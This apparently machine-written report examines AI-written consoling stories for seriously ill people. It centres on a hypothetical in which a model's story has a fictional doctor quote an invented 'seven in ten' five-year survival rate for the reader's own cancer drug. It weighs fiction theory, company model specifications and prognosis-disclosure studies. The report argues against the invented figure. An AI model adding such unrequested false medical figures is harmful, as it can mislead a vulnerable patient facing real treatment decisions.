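# Invented survival odds and recovery timelines in AI-written stories for seriously ill people

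## Which stories and which figures are in question

People who are seriously ill sometimes ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a fictional story that may comfort them or give them hope. This report calls such a story a consoling story. It can contain numbers, such as how many patients survive or the week by which the tumour is gone. If the model made up a number and no data support it, the number is an invented figure. The reader knows the story is fiction, but may soon have to make decisions about a real illness. Philosophers of fiction, medical ethicists, psychologists who study what readers learn from stories, and doctors who care for the dying have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly without AI in mind.

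In a made-up case, a woman has an incurable cancer. Median survival for people in her position who take the chemotherapy on offer is about 12 months. She must soon choose between more chemotherapy and comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to lengthen life. She tells a model her diagnosis and the name of her drug, and asks for a hopeful story about someone like her. The model writes about Rosa, who has the same cancer and takes the same drug. Rosa's doctor says that seven in ten people on this treatment are alive after five years. Rosa's scans are clear by the sixth week, and the story ends with her recovered and digging in her vegetable garden.

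### What Rosa's story contains

The woman asked for a story in which Rosa recovers, and Rosa does. Rosa is fictional, so nobody can check what happened to her, and her recovery doesn't contradict any statistic about the disease. Writers often make a character an exception to such statistics.

The doctor's remark about seven in ten is different because the woman did not ask for it and it is about real people on this treatment rather than Rosa. Hospitals and cancer registries record these patients' deaths, so an oncologist could compare the remark with the records even if Rosa were not in the story.

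The clear scans are harder to classify. The sentence reports one event in one invented life, but a patient on the same drug who hasn't reached her sixth week can easily take it as a rule about when the drug works. A recovery timeline like this contains no percentage and no general statement, so the reader has to do the generalising. The wording affects how readily she does so. "By the sixth week, to everyone's astonishment" suggests that the timing was unusual, while "by the sixth week, right on schedule" comes close to stating a rule.

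The story also includes details that match the reader's own case: the name of the cancer, its stage and the drug. These details contain no prognosis (the expected course of the illness), but they determine which patients the number describes. If Rosa had an unnamed illness, "seven in ten" would not describe any group of patients that the woman could recognise as hers. Once the story names the woman's drug, the number describes people like her. She supplied these details in her request, and they are probably a good part of why the story feels written for her.

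### Median survival and five-year survival

The doctor's figure and the woman's own prognosis use different measures, which makes the conflict between them easy to miss.

Median survival is the time by which half of a group of patients have died. The Canadian Cancer Society's entry *median survival* gives the example of a 12-month median, where half the patients are still alive 12 months after diagnosis or treatment. The median doesn't show how much longer those patients live. The National Cancer Institute's entry *median survival* allows counting from either diagnosis or the start of treatment, so two medians for the same disease can differ just because they are counted from different points.

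Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis or another stated starting point. Mayo Clinic's *Cancer survival rate* gives an overall five-year rate of 77 percent for bladder cancer, measured from diagnosis. An overall rate pools people of all ages and states of health, so a particular patient's chances may be much better or much worse. Patients who are alive at five years are not necessarily cured. The National Cancer Institute's entry *five-year survival rate* notes that the disease may or may not have come back.

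If median survival on the woman's treatment is 12 months, half the patients have died by then. The number of survivors can only fall after that, so at most half are alive at year five, and seven in ten is impossible. The true share is probably far below half. As an illustration, if the number of survivors halved each year, 50 of 100 patients would be alive after one year, 25 after two, 12 or 13 after three, 6 after four and about 3 after five. Real groups rarely follow such a regular pattern, and in some cancers a minority live for many years. A patient who has heard only "about a year" from her own doctor, and has never had to think about how median survival relates to five-year survival, may not see that Rosa's doctor has contradicted it.

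### AI-written stories about illness and hardship

Rosa's story is hypothetical, but models already write stories for people in difficulty, and several research groups have looked at how people receive them.

The largest of these studies deals with everyday troubles, not illness. In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited 346 people aged 18 to 25 (174 online crowdworkers and 172 students). Each participant picked a negative thought that often bothered them, such as the thought that they had achieved less than other people, and described their circumstances. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read either a human-written story about that thought or a version that OpenAI's GPT-4 had rewritten around their description, and did not tell them which they had.

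On a seven-point scale, crowdworkers found the stories rewritten by GPT-4 more relatable than the human-written ones (5.75 against 5.16), and their belief in the negative thought fell further after reading them (by 0.64 points against 0.26). Students also found the rewritten stories more relatable, but the difference in how much their belief fell could be due to chance. Neither group rated the human-written stories significantly more authentic. This is good evidence that a model can fit a story to a reader without making it seem inauthentic, but participants gave their ratings in a single sitting, and GPT-4 worked from a real person's account each time.

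Some participants complained that the stories, both human-written and rewritten, were too positive, especially when they felt that their own situation was out of their control. Some wanted open endings. A woman with an incurable cancer has less control over her situation than any of them, so she might share the complaint, or she might equally want the happy ending more than they did. The study recruited nobody in her position, so it cannot show which. Bhattacharjee and colleagues thought that stories for people with severe conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, would probably need a clinician's involvement before delivery.

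One of their sample stories contains something close to a recovery timeline. In the human-written original, the narrator trusts somebody completely for the first time and is "left shattered for 7 years". In GPT-4's version, this becomes a heartbreak that "took me seven years to recover from". The researchers had put the original in the prompt and told the model to add no strategies of its own. Unlike Rosa's sixth week, the seven years came from a true story that a person had written down.

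Older readers respond similarly to personal fit, in a study where the stories do concern health. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, had 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short first-person stories each, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two stories dealt with eating habits and were the same for everyone. The other two were about a habit the reader struggled with, such as walking regularly. Readers rated the personalised stories 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability, again out of seven, and 26 of the 31 chose a personalised story as the most relevant. Half the stories were humorous, which made no measurable difference.

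Two details of that study are more relevant to Rosa than its main result. First, the stories appeared on screen as posts by older adults in online communities, and readers were not told that a model had written them. Average authenticity ratings were above six out of seven for every kind of story. Second, at least one reader considered applying a story's advice to their own life. After reading a personalised story about exercise that centred on a "two-day rule" for keeping a habit going, the reader said, "That two-day rule, that might help me." The rule came from a list of 36 strategies that the researchers had drawn from the scientific literature. But their prompt also let the model devise its own strategy when nothing on the list fitted, and readers had no way to tell which strategies it had invented.

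Quan and colleagues warn that a relatable peer's progress may lend authority to a strategy that does not suit the reader. Rosa could lend authority to a survival figure in the same way. This is an inference, since the stories in the study described only small steps and partial progress, and the prompts ruled out clinical language.

People with long-term illnesses also use models to tell their own stories. For *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), Goel, Mott and Ford interviewed 21 adults in the United States with conditions such as lupus, Crohn's disease and fibromyalgia. The participants used AI to put their memories of symptoms in order, rehearse conversations with doctors and work out what to tell an employer. Some had come to trust it a great deal, and one described a model as a "very good listening doctor". But participants went back to Reddit and patient groups to feel that somebody else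 had been through the same thing. One said "it hits you differently" when it comes from a person.

Part of the comfort in an illness story depends on the belief that somebody lived it. Rosa's story cannot provide that part, because the woman knows Rosa is invented. A survival figure might seem to make up for this, because seven in ten patients would be many real people. If so, the woman may hold on to the number more than to any other part of the story. Nobody has studied whether readers do this.

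Goel and colleagues built a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-4o for their participants to try out and criticise. They instructed the model not to fabricate when it retold a participant's own experience, and to base every concrete fact on the participant's account. When it wrote simulated posts by fellow patients, it was to invent no specifics, give no medical advice and avoid "forced hope". Those rules would have ruled out Rosa's figure of seven in ten. The interviews don't show what the model would have written without them, or how participants would have reacted.

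Storytelling also appears in medical advice. In *Unlikely Storyteller*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 patients' questions from a Chinese consultation website and had another OpenAI model answer each one twice, once without special instructions and once with a short paragraph asking for storytelling, empathy, personal detail and clear explanations. Narrative devices were rare in the doctors' original replies, uncommon in the model's plain answers, and routine in the answers written with the extra paragraph. The researchers coded the texts but did not ask patients how they took them, so the study cannot show that patients like such answers or believe them more. It does show that a short instruction is enough to make a model mix storytelling with medical advice. Someone who gets both stories and medical information from the same chatbot therefore cannot assume that a narrative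 tone means the content is fiction.

Only one of these projects enrols people as ill as the woman in the example. Mayo Clinic's *AI Assisted Personalized Legacy Program* is open to adults whose condition carries a high risk of death, at sites in Minnesota and Arizona. A trained facilitator helps each patient look back over their life, and together they edit the transcript of their sessions into a document the patient can keep and give to family. The trial began in August 2025, according to the trial tracker Syfrah. It plans to enrol 40 patients, with no comparison group, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *AI Assisted Personalized Legacy Program*. The trial is testing whether the programme is practical and whether patients accept it, and Mayo Clinic lists no publications from it yet. Because the document is about the patient's own past, there is little reason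 to include a survival figure.

None of these studies tested how a story with a made-up survival figure for the reader's own disease affects what the reader believes about their chances. The experiments with model-written stories did not set out to recruit seriously ill readers, and the trial with seriously ill patients does not involve fiction. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence of how Rosa's story would affect the woman who asked for it.

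### Three views of the figure

Hardly anyone would object to the model letting Rosa live, but people disagree about the figure "seven in ten". One view is that nothing in the story is a factual claim, because the woman asked for fiction and the number is as much a part of it as Rosa is. An opposing view is that the figure is still a factual claim about a real treatment, whichever character speaks it, and that a false one misinforms the woman about her own disease. A third view is that comfort can justify the figure, because a frightened person asked for hope and the number gives it to her. This defence matters only to someone who already accepts that the figure is a claim, since otherwise there is no falsehood to excuse.

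## Does a survival figure in a requested story make a claim about the world?

The sixteenth-century poet Philip Sidney argued that poets cannot lie because they affirm nothing. Most philosophers of fiction still accept some version of this. If a novelist writes that it rained in Vienna on a certain Tuesday, a reader who complains that the weather records show otherwise has mistaken the novel for a factual account. This view is a starting point for defending the "seven in ten" in Rosa's story.

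### The figure as part of the fiction

The defence is stronger for Rosa's story than for most novels. The woman asked for the story and knows that the model made Rosa up, so she has good reason to think it made up Rosa's doctor too. The figure also comes from the doctor, as reported by a narrator, and not from the model in its own voice. If the woman wants to know her real chances, she can ask about them outside the story. A defender might add that it is condescending to assume her illness keeps her from distinguishing a story from a prognosis.

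Critics of the figure accept Rosa's recovery, although Rosa takes the same drug as the woman and does far better on it than patients usually do. If they trust the woman not to read the recovery as a forecast, they should explain why they don't trust her to treat the number the same way.

The rules that AI companies write for their models give this defence considerable support. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward in the first person as true. The norms do not cover performative assertions, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore write a persuasive essay, play a role or tell a lie at the user's request without breaching these norms, even if what it says is false.

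Anthropic also discusses a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask what Claude thinks of tarot. A consoling story seems to be a similar framework. Anthropic urges care with alternative medicine, where an answer within the framework could hurt someone, but mainly to avoid harm rather than dishonesty.

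OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article about the economy. OpenAI says the model should supply them, and that doing so isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". In the same edition, OpenAI asks models to be willing to write untrue things where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, and its first example is creative writing. Rosa's story is creative writing that contains made-up statistics.

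OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. It announced the largest revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That revision reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. But he covered only changes that looked new and important, and one of his headings is "Do Not Lie", so the 2025 wording may not match the current rules on lying.

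Both companies also forbid comforting falsehoods. Anthropic rules out even white lies. In its example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI describes a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. Answering that she surely will is a violation, because the model would be lying to reduce the user's anxiety. The 2025 edition also tells models to avoid "unrealistic reassurances", but only in its guidance on mental health.

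If the woman asked directly whether she was likely to live, the rules against white lies would clearly forbid the answer "seven in ten people do". A defender will say that those rules don't apply to the story, because the model isn't telling her anything there. The disagreement is therefore about whether the doctor's line tells the woman something about her own treatment.

### How the real world gets into a story

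No story describes its world completely. Conan Doyle never mentions that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but it is true in the stories because Holmes lives in Baker Street and the London of the stories has the same layout as the real one. The philosopher David Lewis used this example in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), where he tried to explain how so much that an author never wrote can be true in a story.

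Lewis's first proposal starts from possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if some such world where it holds is closer to the real world than any such world where it fails. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Baker Street is near Paddington because moving it would depart needlessly from reality.

Lewis saw that this proposal lets too many real-world facts into a story. A zoologist had argued that the snake in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" was a Russell's viper, which cannot climb a bell rope, so Holmes never solved the case. The zoologist is right under the first proposal. Lewis therefore offered another version, in which the background is what the community that produced the story openly believed about the world. Hardly any of Conan Doyle's first readers knew that a Russell's viper cannot climb a rope, so that fact is not part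 of the story's background, and Holmes did solve the case.

Lewis didn't discuss survival rates, but his two proposals give different answers about whether Rosa's doctor is right. If we fill in the story with facts about the real world, as the zoologist did, the doctor is mistaken, because a world where the drug works as it does here and one doctor gets a number wrong is arguably closer to ours than a world where the drug saves most patients. If we fill it in with common beliefs, the doctor is right, because most people have no idea how long patients live on this drug but believe that oncologists know. The second answer fits how most people would read the story. It also explains why the line is so easy to accept, since the woman knows little about survival on the drug herself and trusts doctors to know.

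Stacie Friend defends a simpler principle in "The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds" (2017), that readers assume whatever is really true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. The woman will assume that chemotherapy in Rosa's world is given through a vein and makes people tired. Nothing in the story shows her that the writer kept these facts and replaced only the survival rate.

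None of this makes the figure a claim about the real world yet. Lewis and Friend explain how facts get from the world into a story, and a defender of the figure can accept everything they say. Seven in ten would be true in the story, just as it is true in the story that Rosa has a garden. A critic needs to show that the figure also carries over from the story to the real world.

Tamar Gendler uses the word "export" for carrying things from a story back into one's view of the real world. In "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000), she asked why readers who will happily imagine a dragon refuse to imagine that killing a baby was right because the baby was a girl. Her answer is that readers export things from stories, and they resist when they feel invited to export a moral outlook they reject.

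According to Gendler, a reader can export in two ways. She may pick up a fact much as she would from a reliable informant, as when she learns from a historical novel how long a steamer took from Liverpool to New York. Or she may come away seeing her own life differently. Consoling stories are mostly meant to do the second. When Rosa digs in her garden, the woman begins to think about what she would like to do this spring. The survival figure can hardly work that way, because it is a general statement about a real drug from someone who ought to know. A reader who exports it will take it as a fact, like the length of the crossing.

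Readers take facts about the real world from a story only where they think the story matches reality. A realistic story that names the reader's own cancer and drug strongly suggests that its medical facts are real.

### Whether a story can assert anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence in a work of fiction can be an assertion, but few hold that it never can. If it never could, a defender could reasonably say that a woman who picks up a survival rate from a story is responsible for her own mistake.

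Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), defined fiction by the author's intention that readers make-believe what they read, but he allowed that this intention can change from one passage to the next. When Walter Scott interrupts *Guy Mannering* to describe the condition of gypsies in Scotland, Currie takes him to be making assertions. Rosa's doctor speaks in the middle of a scene, so on Currie's account the line is probably make-believe, which seems to help the defender. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Currie is sceptical about how much people learn from fiction, partly because so little holds novelists to the facts. A careful reader could take that as a reason not to rely on the doctor.

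Friend objects to defining fiction by an invitation to imagine. In "Fiction as a Genre" (2012), she treats fiction and nonfiction as genres, which create expectations about a work without fixing the status of every sentence in it. Readers of a historical novel, for example, expect the author to have invented the conversations but researched the battles. If Friend is right, how the woman should take the survival figure depends on what people expect of medical details in realistic stories about illness, not just on her having asked for a "story".

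Manuel García-Carpintero goes further in "Assertions in Fictions" (2019). He argues that authors can assert things indirectly by inviting readers to imagine them, just as somebody can ask for a window to be closed by saying "it's cold in here." Mitchell Green denies that anybody can assert something indirectly. If Green is right, the doctor's line can suggest that the drug saves most patients but can't assert it.

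Currie's account also requires an author with intentions, and it is unclear to what extent a language model has them. García-Carpintero's account is easier to apply to a model because he defines assertion by a rule, roughly that people should assert only what they are in a position to pass on as knowledge. A made-up survival rate breaks that rule regardless of what happened inside the model that produced it.

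There is no agreed answer on whether the doctor's line is strictly an assertion, but the fact that a story is fiction doesn't mean that nothing in it can be a claim. The companies' rules seem to support the defender less when applied to one sentence instead of the whole story. Anthropic calls an assertion performative only if both speakers know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's views. The woman knows this about Rosa's life but may well not know it about the survival rate, which a well-informed writer could have looked up. OpenAI's phrase about a reasonable expectation of truth also applies differently to Rosa and to the number. The satirist in OpenAI's example had asked for false statistics and knew that they were false, while the woman had done neither.

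The critic has the better case. In a realistic story about the reader's own illness, a survival figure works as a claim about a real treatment, even if some philosophers would not call it an assertion.

### What the woman agreed to

Whether the claim deceives her is a separate question. Anthropic defines deception as trying to give someone false beliefs that they haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

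When the woman consented to a happy ending, she agreed to imagine things that aren't true, and perhaps to feel better for an evening than the facts warrant. She did not agree to believe something false about her drug. Similarly, people who buy tickets for a mind-reading act agree to let the performer fool them about how he knew their card, but a widow in the audience has not agreed to go home believing that he spoke to her husband.

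Under Anthropic's definition, deception also depends on what the woman would agree to if she understood. Suppose the model told her beforehand that the doctor in the story would quote a survival rate for her drug, that the true rate was much lower, and that she might come away believing the false one. Many people would surely tell it to leave the number out. Some might want the number anyway, and for them it would not count as deception, because the definition requires both that the person hasn't consented and that she wouldn't. But this kind of consent is hard to make sense of, because someone who understands that a number is false can't believe it unless she forgets what she agreed to. Some patients prefer not to know their chances, but that is different from wanting to believe something false about them.

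The weakest part of the deception charge is the claim that the model was "attempting" to deceive. A model may produce "seven in ten" because doctors in stories tend to quote encouraging numbers, with no aim of changing what the woman believes about her treatment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this could provide evidence either way. If the reasoning included a median survival of 12 months and then a decision to use seven in ten so that she would feel better about her chances, it would be hard to call that anything but an attempt. The charge would have little support if the reasoning covered only the need for a warm hospital scene.

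Deception is also only one of several things that might have gone wrong. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, and many philosophers add that the liar must intend to deceive. The figure is a lie only if it counts as an assertion and the model had some grasp that the real rate was lower. A writer can deceive without saying anything false, for example by giving the woman a genuine survival rate for her cancer but leaving out that it is for an early stage. A text can also mislead without anyone intending it, when a reasonable reader comes away with a false belief. And a writer who gives a number with no reason to think it right, where somebody may rely on it, is careless.

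The clearest fault in Rosa's story is carelessness, and the figure is liable to mislead. Calling it a lie or a deception would require evidence of how the model arrived at it, which the story doesn't provide.

This verdict is milder than some critics would like, but it doesn't excuse the figure. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more confidence than it has, and says it should never try to create a false impression, including through "misleading implicature", where a statement suggests something false without saying it. Anthropic also generally holds what a model does unasked to a higher standard than what it does on request. It compares this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than on the client's instructions. The woman requested the story, but the model added the survival rate on its own.

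### Taking the figure out

The figure adds nothing to what the woman asked for, which was a hopeful story about someone like her. Without the doctor's sentence, Rosa still recovers and the doctor can still come in smiling.

She may have lost some of the comfort, as a defender might say. But if the number cheered her because she believed it was true of her drug, it was working as a claim about the world, and the claim was false. If she didn't believe that, it is hard to see what an invented figure of seven in ten could add to Rosa's recovery.

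Realism is a reason to include some clinical detail in the story, since exact details make a scene convincing, and a convincing scene can move a reader who doesn't believe any of the details individually. But the paper gown or the long wait for the scan results would make the scene just as convincing as a survival figure, without telling a seriously ill reader anything about her odds.

The test alone can't show that a detail should be removed. It can only show that the woman would lose nothing she requested if it were, in which case even a modest risk of misleading her is reason enough to remove it. She didn't ask for a vegetable garden either, and the story would work without one, but the garden carries no such risk. The clear scans in the sixth week are an intermediate case, because time has to pass for Rosa to recover, but the story doesn't need to name the week.

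OpenAI similarly advises models to omit inessential details they are uncertain about from factual answers, but its next sentence exempts creative writing. Anthropic describes a case closer to the woman's, in which a person facing a difficult diagnosis may want to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Claude may withhold that information, and may need to find out gently how much the person wants to know. A model writing Rosa's story can therefore leave numbers out, rather than choose between a frightening true one and a reassuring false one.

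### Harder cases

The answer can depend on who in the story gives the figure. Suppose the seven-in-ten figure comes from Rosa's brother-in-law, who sells supplements and has been wrong throughout the story. Then it is true in the story only that he said it, and a sensible reader won't apply the number to real life. This is harder in a hopeful plot, because Rosa recovers and her recovery looks like proof that he was right. An unreliable speaker protects the reader only if the story makes clear that he is still wrong about the odds, which is awkward in a story meant to comfort.

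A fantasy setting usually removes the problem. If seven in ten characters survive after drinking a healer's moonflower tea, readers learn nothing false about cancer treatment. But this applies only to what the fantasy visibly changes. If a dragon takes the woman's actual chemotherapy and a dragon oncologist quotes a five-year survival rate for it, making the characters dragons does little to show that the number is invented.

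A survival rate for an invented disease describes no real group of patients, but readers can still recognize a thinly disguised illness, as they recognize real politicians under false names in novels. If the made-up illness begins in the same organ as the woman's cancer, has spread as far and forces the same choice between chemotherapy and comfort care, she is likely to read it as her own. The survival rate becomes safer to include as the writer changes more of these details.

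A user may also ask for a number. If she writes "have the doctor tell Rosa what the real survival rate is", she is asking for information within a story, and the ordinary standards for a factual answer apply. If she writes "have the doctor give Rosa wonderful odds", she is knowingly asking for an invented figure, much like OpenAI's satirist. In 2025, OpenAI allowed users to override its rule against lying, but only by explicit instruction. Mowshowitz reports that users can still explicitly override rules at this level in the 2026 edition. The request for wonderful odds is explicit, whereas a request for a hopeful story is at most an implicit request for false odds. A model might still reasonably ask the user who requests wonderful odds whether she wants to know the real ones.

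Or she may supply the number herself, asking for a story about Rosa because "most people on this drug are cured". The model then repeats her mistake and gives it a doctor's authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The 2025 Model Spec already listed gently correcting factual errors as one way to serve a user's long-term goals. She may not welcome a correction when she has asked for comfort, but the model can at least avoid having the doctor repeat the false premise.

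The defender's case is strongest when the user says that she knows the figure is false and wants it anyway. She and the model then both know that the number is nobody's actual view, and she has explicitly agreed to it. It is therefore a performative assertion in Anthropic's full sense, and the model has not been dishonest with her. The remaining worries are practical. She may later remember the number and forget that it was made up, which experiments on memory and belief would need to test. She may also show the story to her husband, who has not agreed to an invented figure and may be helping her decide about the chemotherapy.

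### Whether every novelist would need a fact-checker

The obvious objection is that this argument would also apply to ordinary fiction. Novels and films are full of mistakes about guns, courtrooms and comas. If a false survival rate in a story is a claim about the world, so are these mistakes, and nobody could write a trial scene without having a lawyer check it. Readers don't hold fiction to that standard, and most would dislike the result if they did.

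A realistic setting makes a detail read as fact, but how much care a writer should take over that detail depends on what the reader stands to lose. Conan Doyle's snake appears in a fairly realistic setting, and some of his readers probably did pick up a false belief about vipers. Almost nobody has to make a decision that depends on whether a viper can climb a rope, but the woman's decision about chemotherapy depends partly on her chance of being alive in five years.

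The standard is also easier to meet for Rosa's story than for a novel. A novelist writes for strangers, whereas the woman put her diagnosis and the name of her drug into the request. Meeting the standard also takes no fact-checking, because the story can leave out the survival rate.

Cancer patients read novels too, so a novelist who gives a false cure rate for a real drug in a realistic novel about the disease has also been a little careless. The novelist's fault is smaller than the model's because the novelist had no particular patient in mind, and a reader has less reason to think the number describes her own case. The novelist also makes the mistake in only one book, while a model that habitually has fictional doctors quote encouraging numbers will repeat it for many of the patients who ask for stories.

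Even if the figure is pure fiction, Claude still has to consider the harm it could do. Anthropic applies its honesty principles only to Claude's own assertions and leaves everything else to its principles on avoiding harm. Under those principles, Claude should weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be, how vulnerable the people involved are, and whether they consented. Each of these factors counts against including a false survival rate for a dying woman's own drug.

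The same principles count against overreacting. Anthropic warns Claude not to assume that an unhelpful response is safe, and it includes creative work and emotional value among the benefits Claude should weigh. The objection to the survival figure is not a reason to change the story's ending. A model that refused to write about Rosa, or surrounded her with disclaimers, would deny the woman something good to avoid one bad sentence.

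## Can hope or a wish not to know justify an invented figure?

Someone can accept that "seven in ten" is a false claim about a real drug and still want it in Rosa's story because it is comforting. Doctors and families told kind falsehoods to dying people long before chatbots, and their reasons apply to the story too.

### The case for comfort

On one view, hope is good to have even if it doesn't lengthen the woman's life or help her through chemotherapy. If she spends an evening believing that she will probably be alive in five years, that evening was still a good one even if she dies the following spring.

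Some patients say as much about their own care. In interviews for *Disclosure of true medical information*, people in Bangladesh described families who ask clinicians to hide a bad prognosis. One patient whose doctors had done so thought that the truth "may have caused me panic". Patients also avoid the subject themselves. Dying patients quoted in *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients* seldom asked how long they had, and one said, "The physician hasn't got my timetable." *Communication with Relatives and Collusion in Palliative Care* describes one form of this avoidance, the "recovery plot", in which patients and relatives talk about treatment and getting better but leave out relapse and death to spare each other. Rosa's story, which the woman asked for, is literally a recovery plot.

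A defender can also appeal to the patient's right not to know. Some people would rather not hear their odds, and it would be cruel to insist on telling them. Accuracy also matters less as death comes nearer, because a true survival rate is useful mainly for what a person can do with it, and someone with three weeks left can do little with it but can still be comforted.

In R. K. Narayan's short story "The Doctor's Word", which the psychiatrist Swaminath (2008) retells in *The doctor's dilemma*, a critically ill man wants to make a will if he is unlikely to live. His friend, a doctor, thinks he has a good chance if he gets through the night, and lets him believe he is out of danger. The man takes heart and survives, and Swaminath credits the deception. But Narayan chose that outcome. If the man had died that night, the doctor's kindness would have kept him from making the will he wanted.

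### What patients want to hear

A sizeable minority of patients do prefer not to know. For *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* (2022), van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues surveyed 524 patients with incurable cancer at seven Dutch hospitals. Median survival for people in their position was 12 months or less, so their outlook was much like that of the woman who asked for Rosa's story. A quarter did not want a general estimate of their life expectancy, and 31 percent did not want to know their risk of dying within a year. The real share may be higher, since people who avoid such information were probably less likely to join the survey.

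Patients who didn't want to know their one-year risk mainly wanted to stay optimistic. On a five-point scale, they rated this reason 3.4 on average, compared with 2.3 among those who did want to know. But they also gave an average of 3.4 to gaining a sense of control as a reason for wanting complete information, which suggests that many of them had mixed feelings.

The wish not to know was most common, at 44 percent, among patients on their third or later line of treatment, meaning a new treatment after at least two others. These patients had repeatedly faced decisions about more treatment and might well face them again, so the wish does not belong mainly to people with nothing left to decide. It was also more common among patients who thought they were very unlikely to die within a year (45 percent) than among those who thought it very likely (20 percent). Some people who decline to hear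 the number may be protecting a belief that they will be fine.

Paiva, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) seem to offer better support for comfort in *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*. They interviewed 90 patients at a Brazilian hospital straight after appointments that showed their incurable cancer had progressed or their condition had worsened. Of these patients, 61.8 percent wanted the oncologist to keep their hope up when explaining the prognosis.

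That percentage combines two answers. The larger group, 44.9 percent of the sample, wanted the oncologist to be realistic while trying to maintain hope. Only 16.9 percent wanted the oncologist to attend to hope alone, and the answer they picked referred to "positive information", which needn't be false. In the same interviews, 87.6 percent said they wanted to hear their prognosis. The researchers had excluded anyone who openly refused to discuss it, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common refusal is. Most of the patients were already hopeful, with nearly three quarters putting their chance of a cure above 50 percent, while their oncologists almost always put it at zero.

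Australian patients were more interested in numbers. Hagerty, Butow and colleagues (2004), in *Cancer Patient Preferences for Communication of Prognosis in the Metastatic Setting*, surveyed 126 people who had learned within roughly the previous six months that their cancer had spread and was incurable. The most popular survival figure was the longest survival time with treatment, which 85 percent wanted to know. Average survival interested 81 percent, five-year survival 80 percent, and the chance of living one year 65 percent. These patients tended to prefer the more hopeful of the true figures, which a later section discusses.

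Only 59 percent of the patients wanted to discuss expected survival when they first heard that the cancer had spread, and 38 percent wanted the specialist either to check with them first or to wait until they asked. The most common reason patients gave for turning down survival figures was that nobody could predict survival accurately enough for the figures to be useful.

Preferences vary widely from place to place. In *Cancer patients' awareness of extent of disease*, only about half of 195 patients with advanced cancer wanted to know their life expectancy. A model asked for a hopeful story has little evidence of whether the patient wants to know. Doctors find this hard to judge even with patients they have met. In the Dutch survey, they judged correctly whether a patient wanted to know the one-year risk in 55 percent of cases, hardly better than guessing, although the form had no "don't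 know" option.

### Whether the truth makes patients unhappier

The argument for comforting the woman with an invented figure depends on the assumption that an accurate prognosis would make her feel worse. Most of the evidence on this is correlational, and the findings are mixed.

The American Coping with Cancer study followed 590 people whose cancer had spread and had progressed despite chemotherapy. Paiva and colleagues note that 71 percent of them wanted to know their life expectancy, but only 18 percent recalled a doctor telling them. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020), a review of 18 studies, reports that the patients who recalled a disclosure were not significantly sadder or more worried than the rest once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. They also didn't have a worse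 relationship with their doctors, and they estimated their life expectancy more accurately.

This is only partly reassuring. The results were compatible with patients who recalled a disclosure having anything from slightly lower odds of major depression to about four times the odds. Derry, Reid and Prigerson (2019), in *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information*, also point out that clinicians may be less likely to share a prognosis with distressed patients, who may be afraid to ask. If so, the patients who hear their prognosis were already calmer, and comparing them with other patients will make disclosure look less distressing than it is.

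Later studies have had conflicting results. In Toronto, Brooke D'Mello and colleagues surveyed 188 patients with advanced cancer at a palliative care clinic and found no significant link between patients' beliefs about their prognosis and their well-being. So far the study has appeared only as a short conference abstract, in Traversa and Howell (2024), *Abstracts of the 39th Annual CAPO Conference*, and the abstract doesn't report how large a link the researchers could have missed. In Chile, Pérez-Cruz, San Martín and colleagues surveyed 201 palliative care patients for *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* (2025). The half who knew that their cancer was incurable had more distress and depression, though not clearly more anxiety.

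The Chilean result is the best evidence for the defender, but it comes from a single survey of each patient, so it can't show that knowing caused the distress. Patients who knew were also more likely to say they felt very sick (34 percent against 18 percent), which could explain both their knowledge and their low mood. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that distressed patients may also seek out prognostic information. They list earlier studies from several countries that found links in opposite directions, and think culture may explain some of the disagreement.

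*Psychosocial impact of prognostic genetic testing in uveal melanoma patients* followed people with a cancer of the eye from before they heard a prognosis until afterwards. After patients received a genetic test result that meant a poor prognosis, their depressive symptoms and their fear that the disease would progress both declined slightly, and their general distress didn't change significantly. Depression and fear also declined over time in the comparison group, so the bad news probably didn't cause the improvement, but there was no sign that it did lasting harm.

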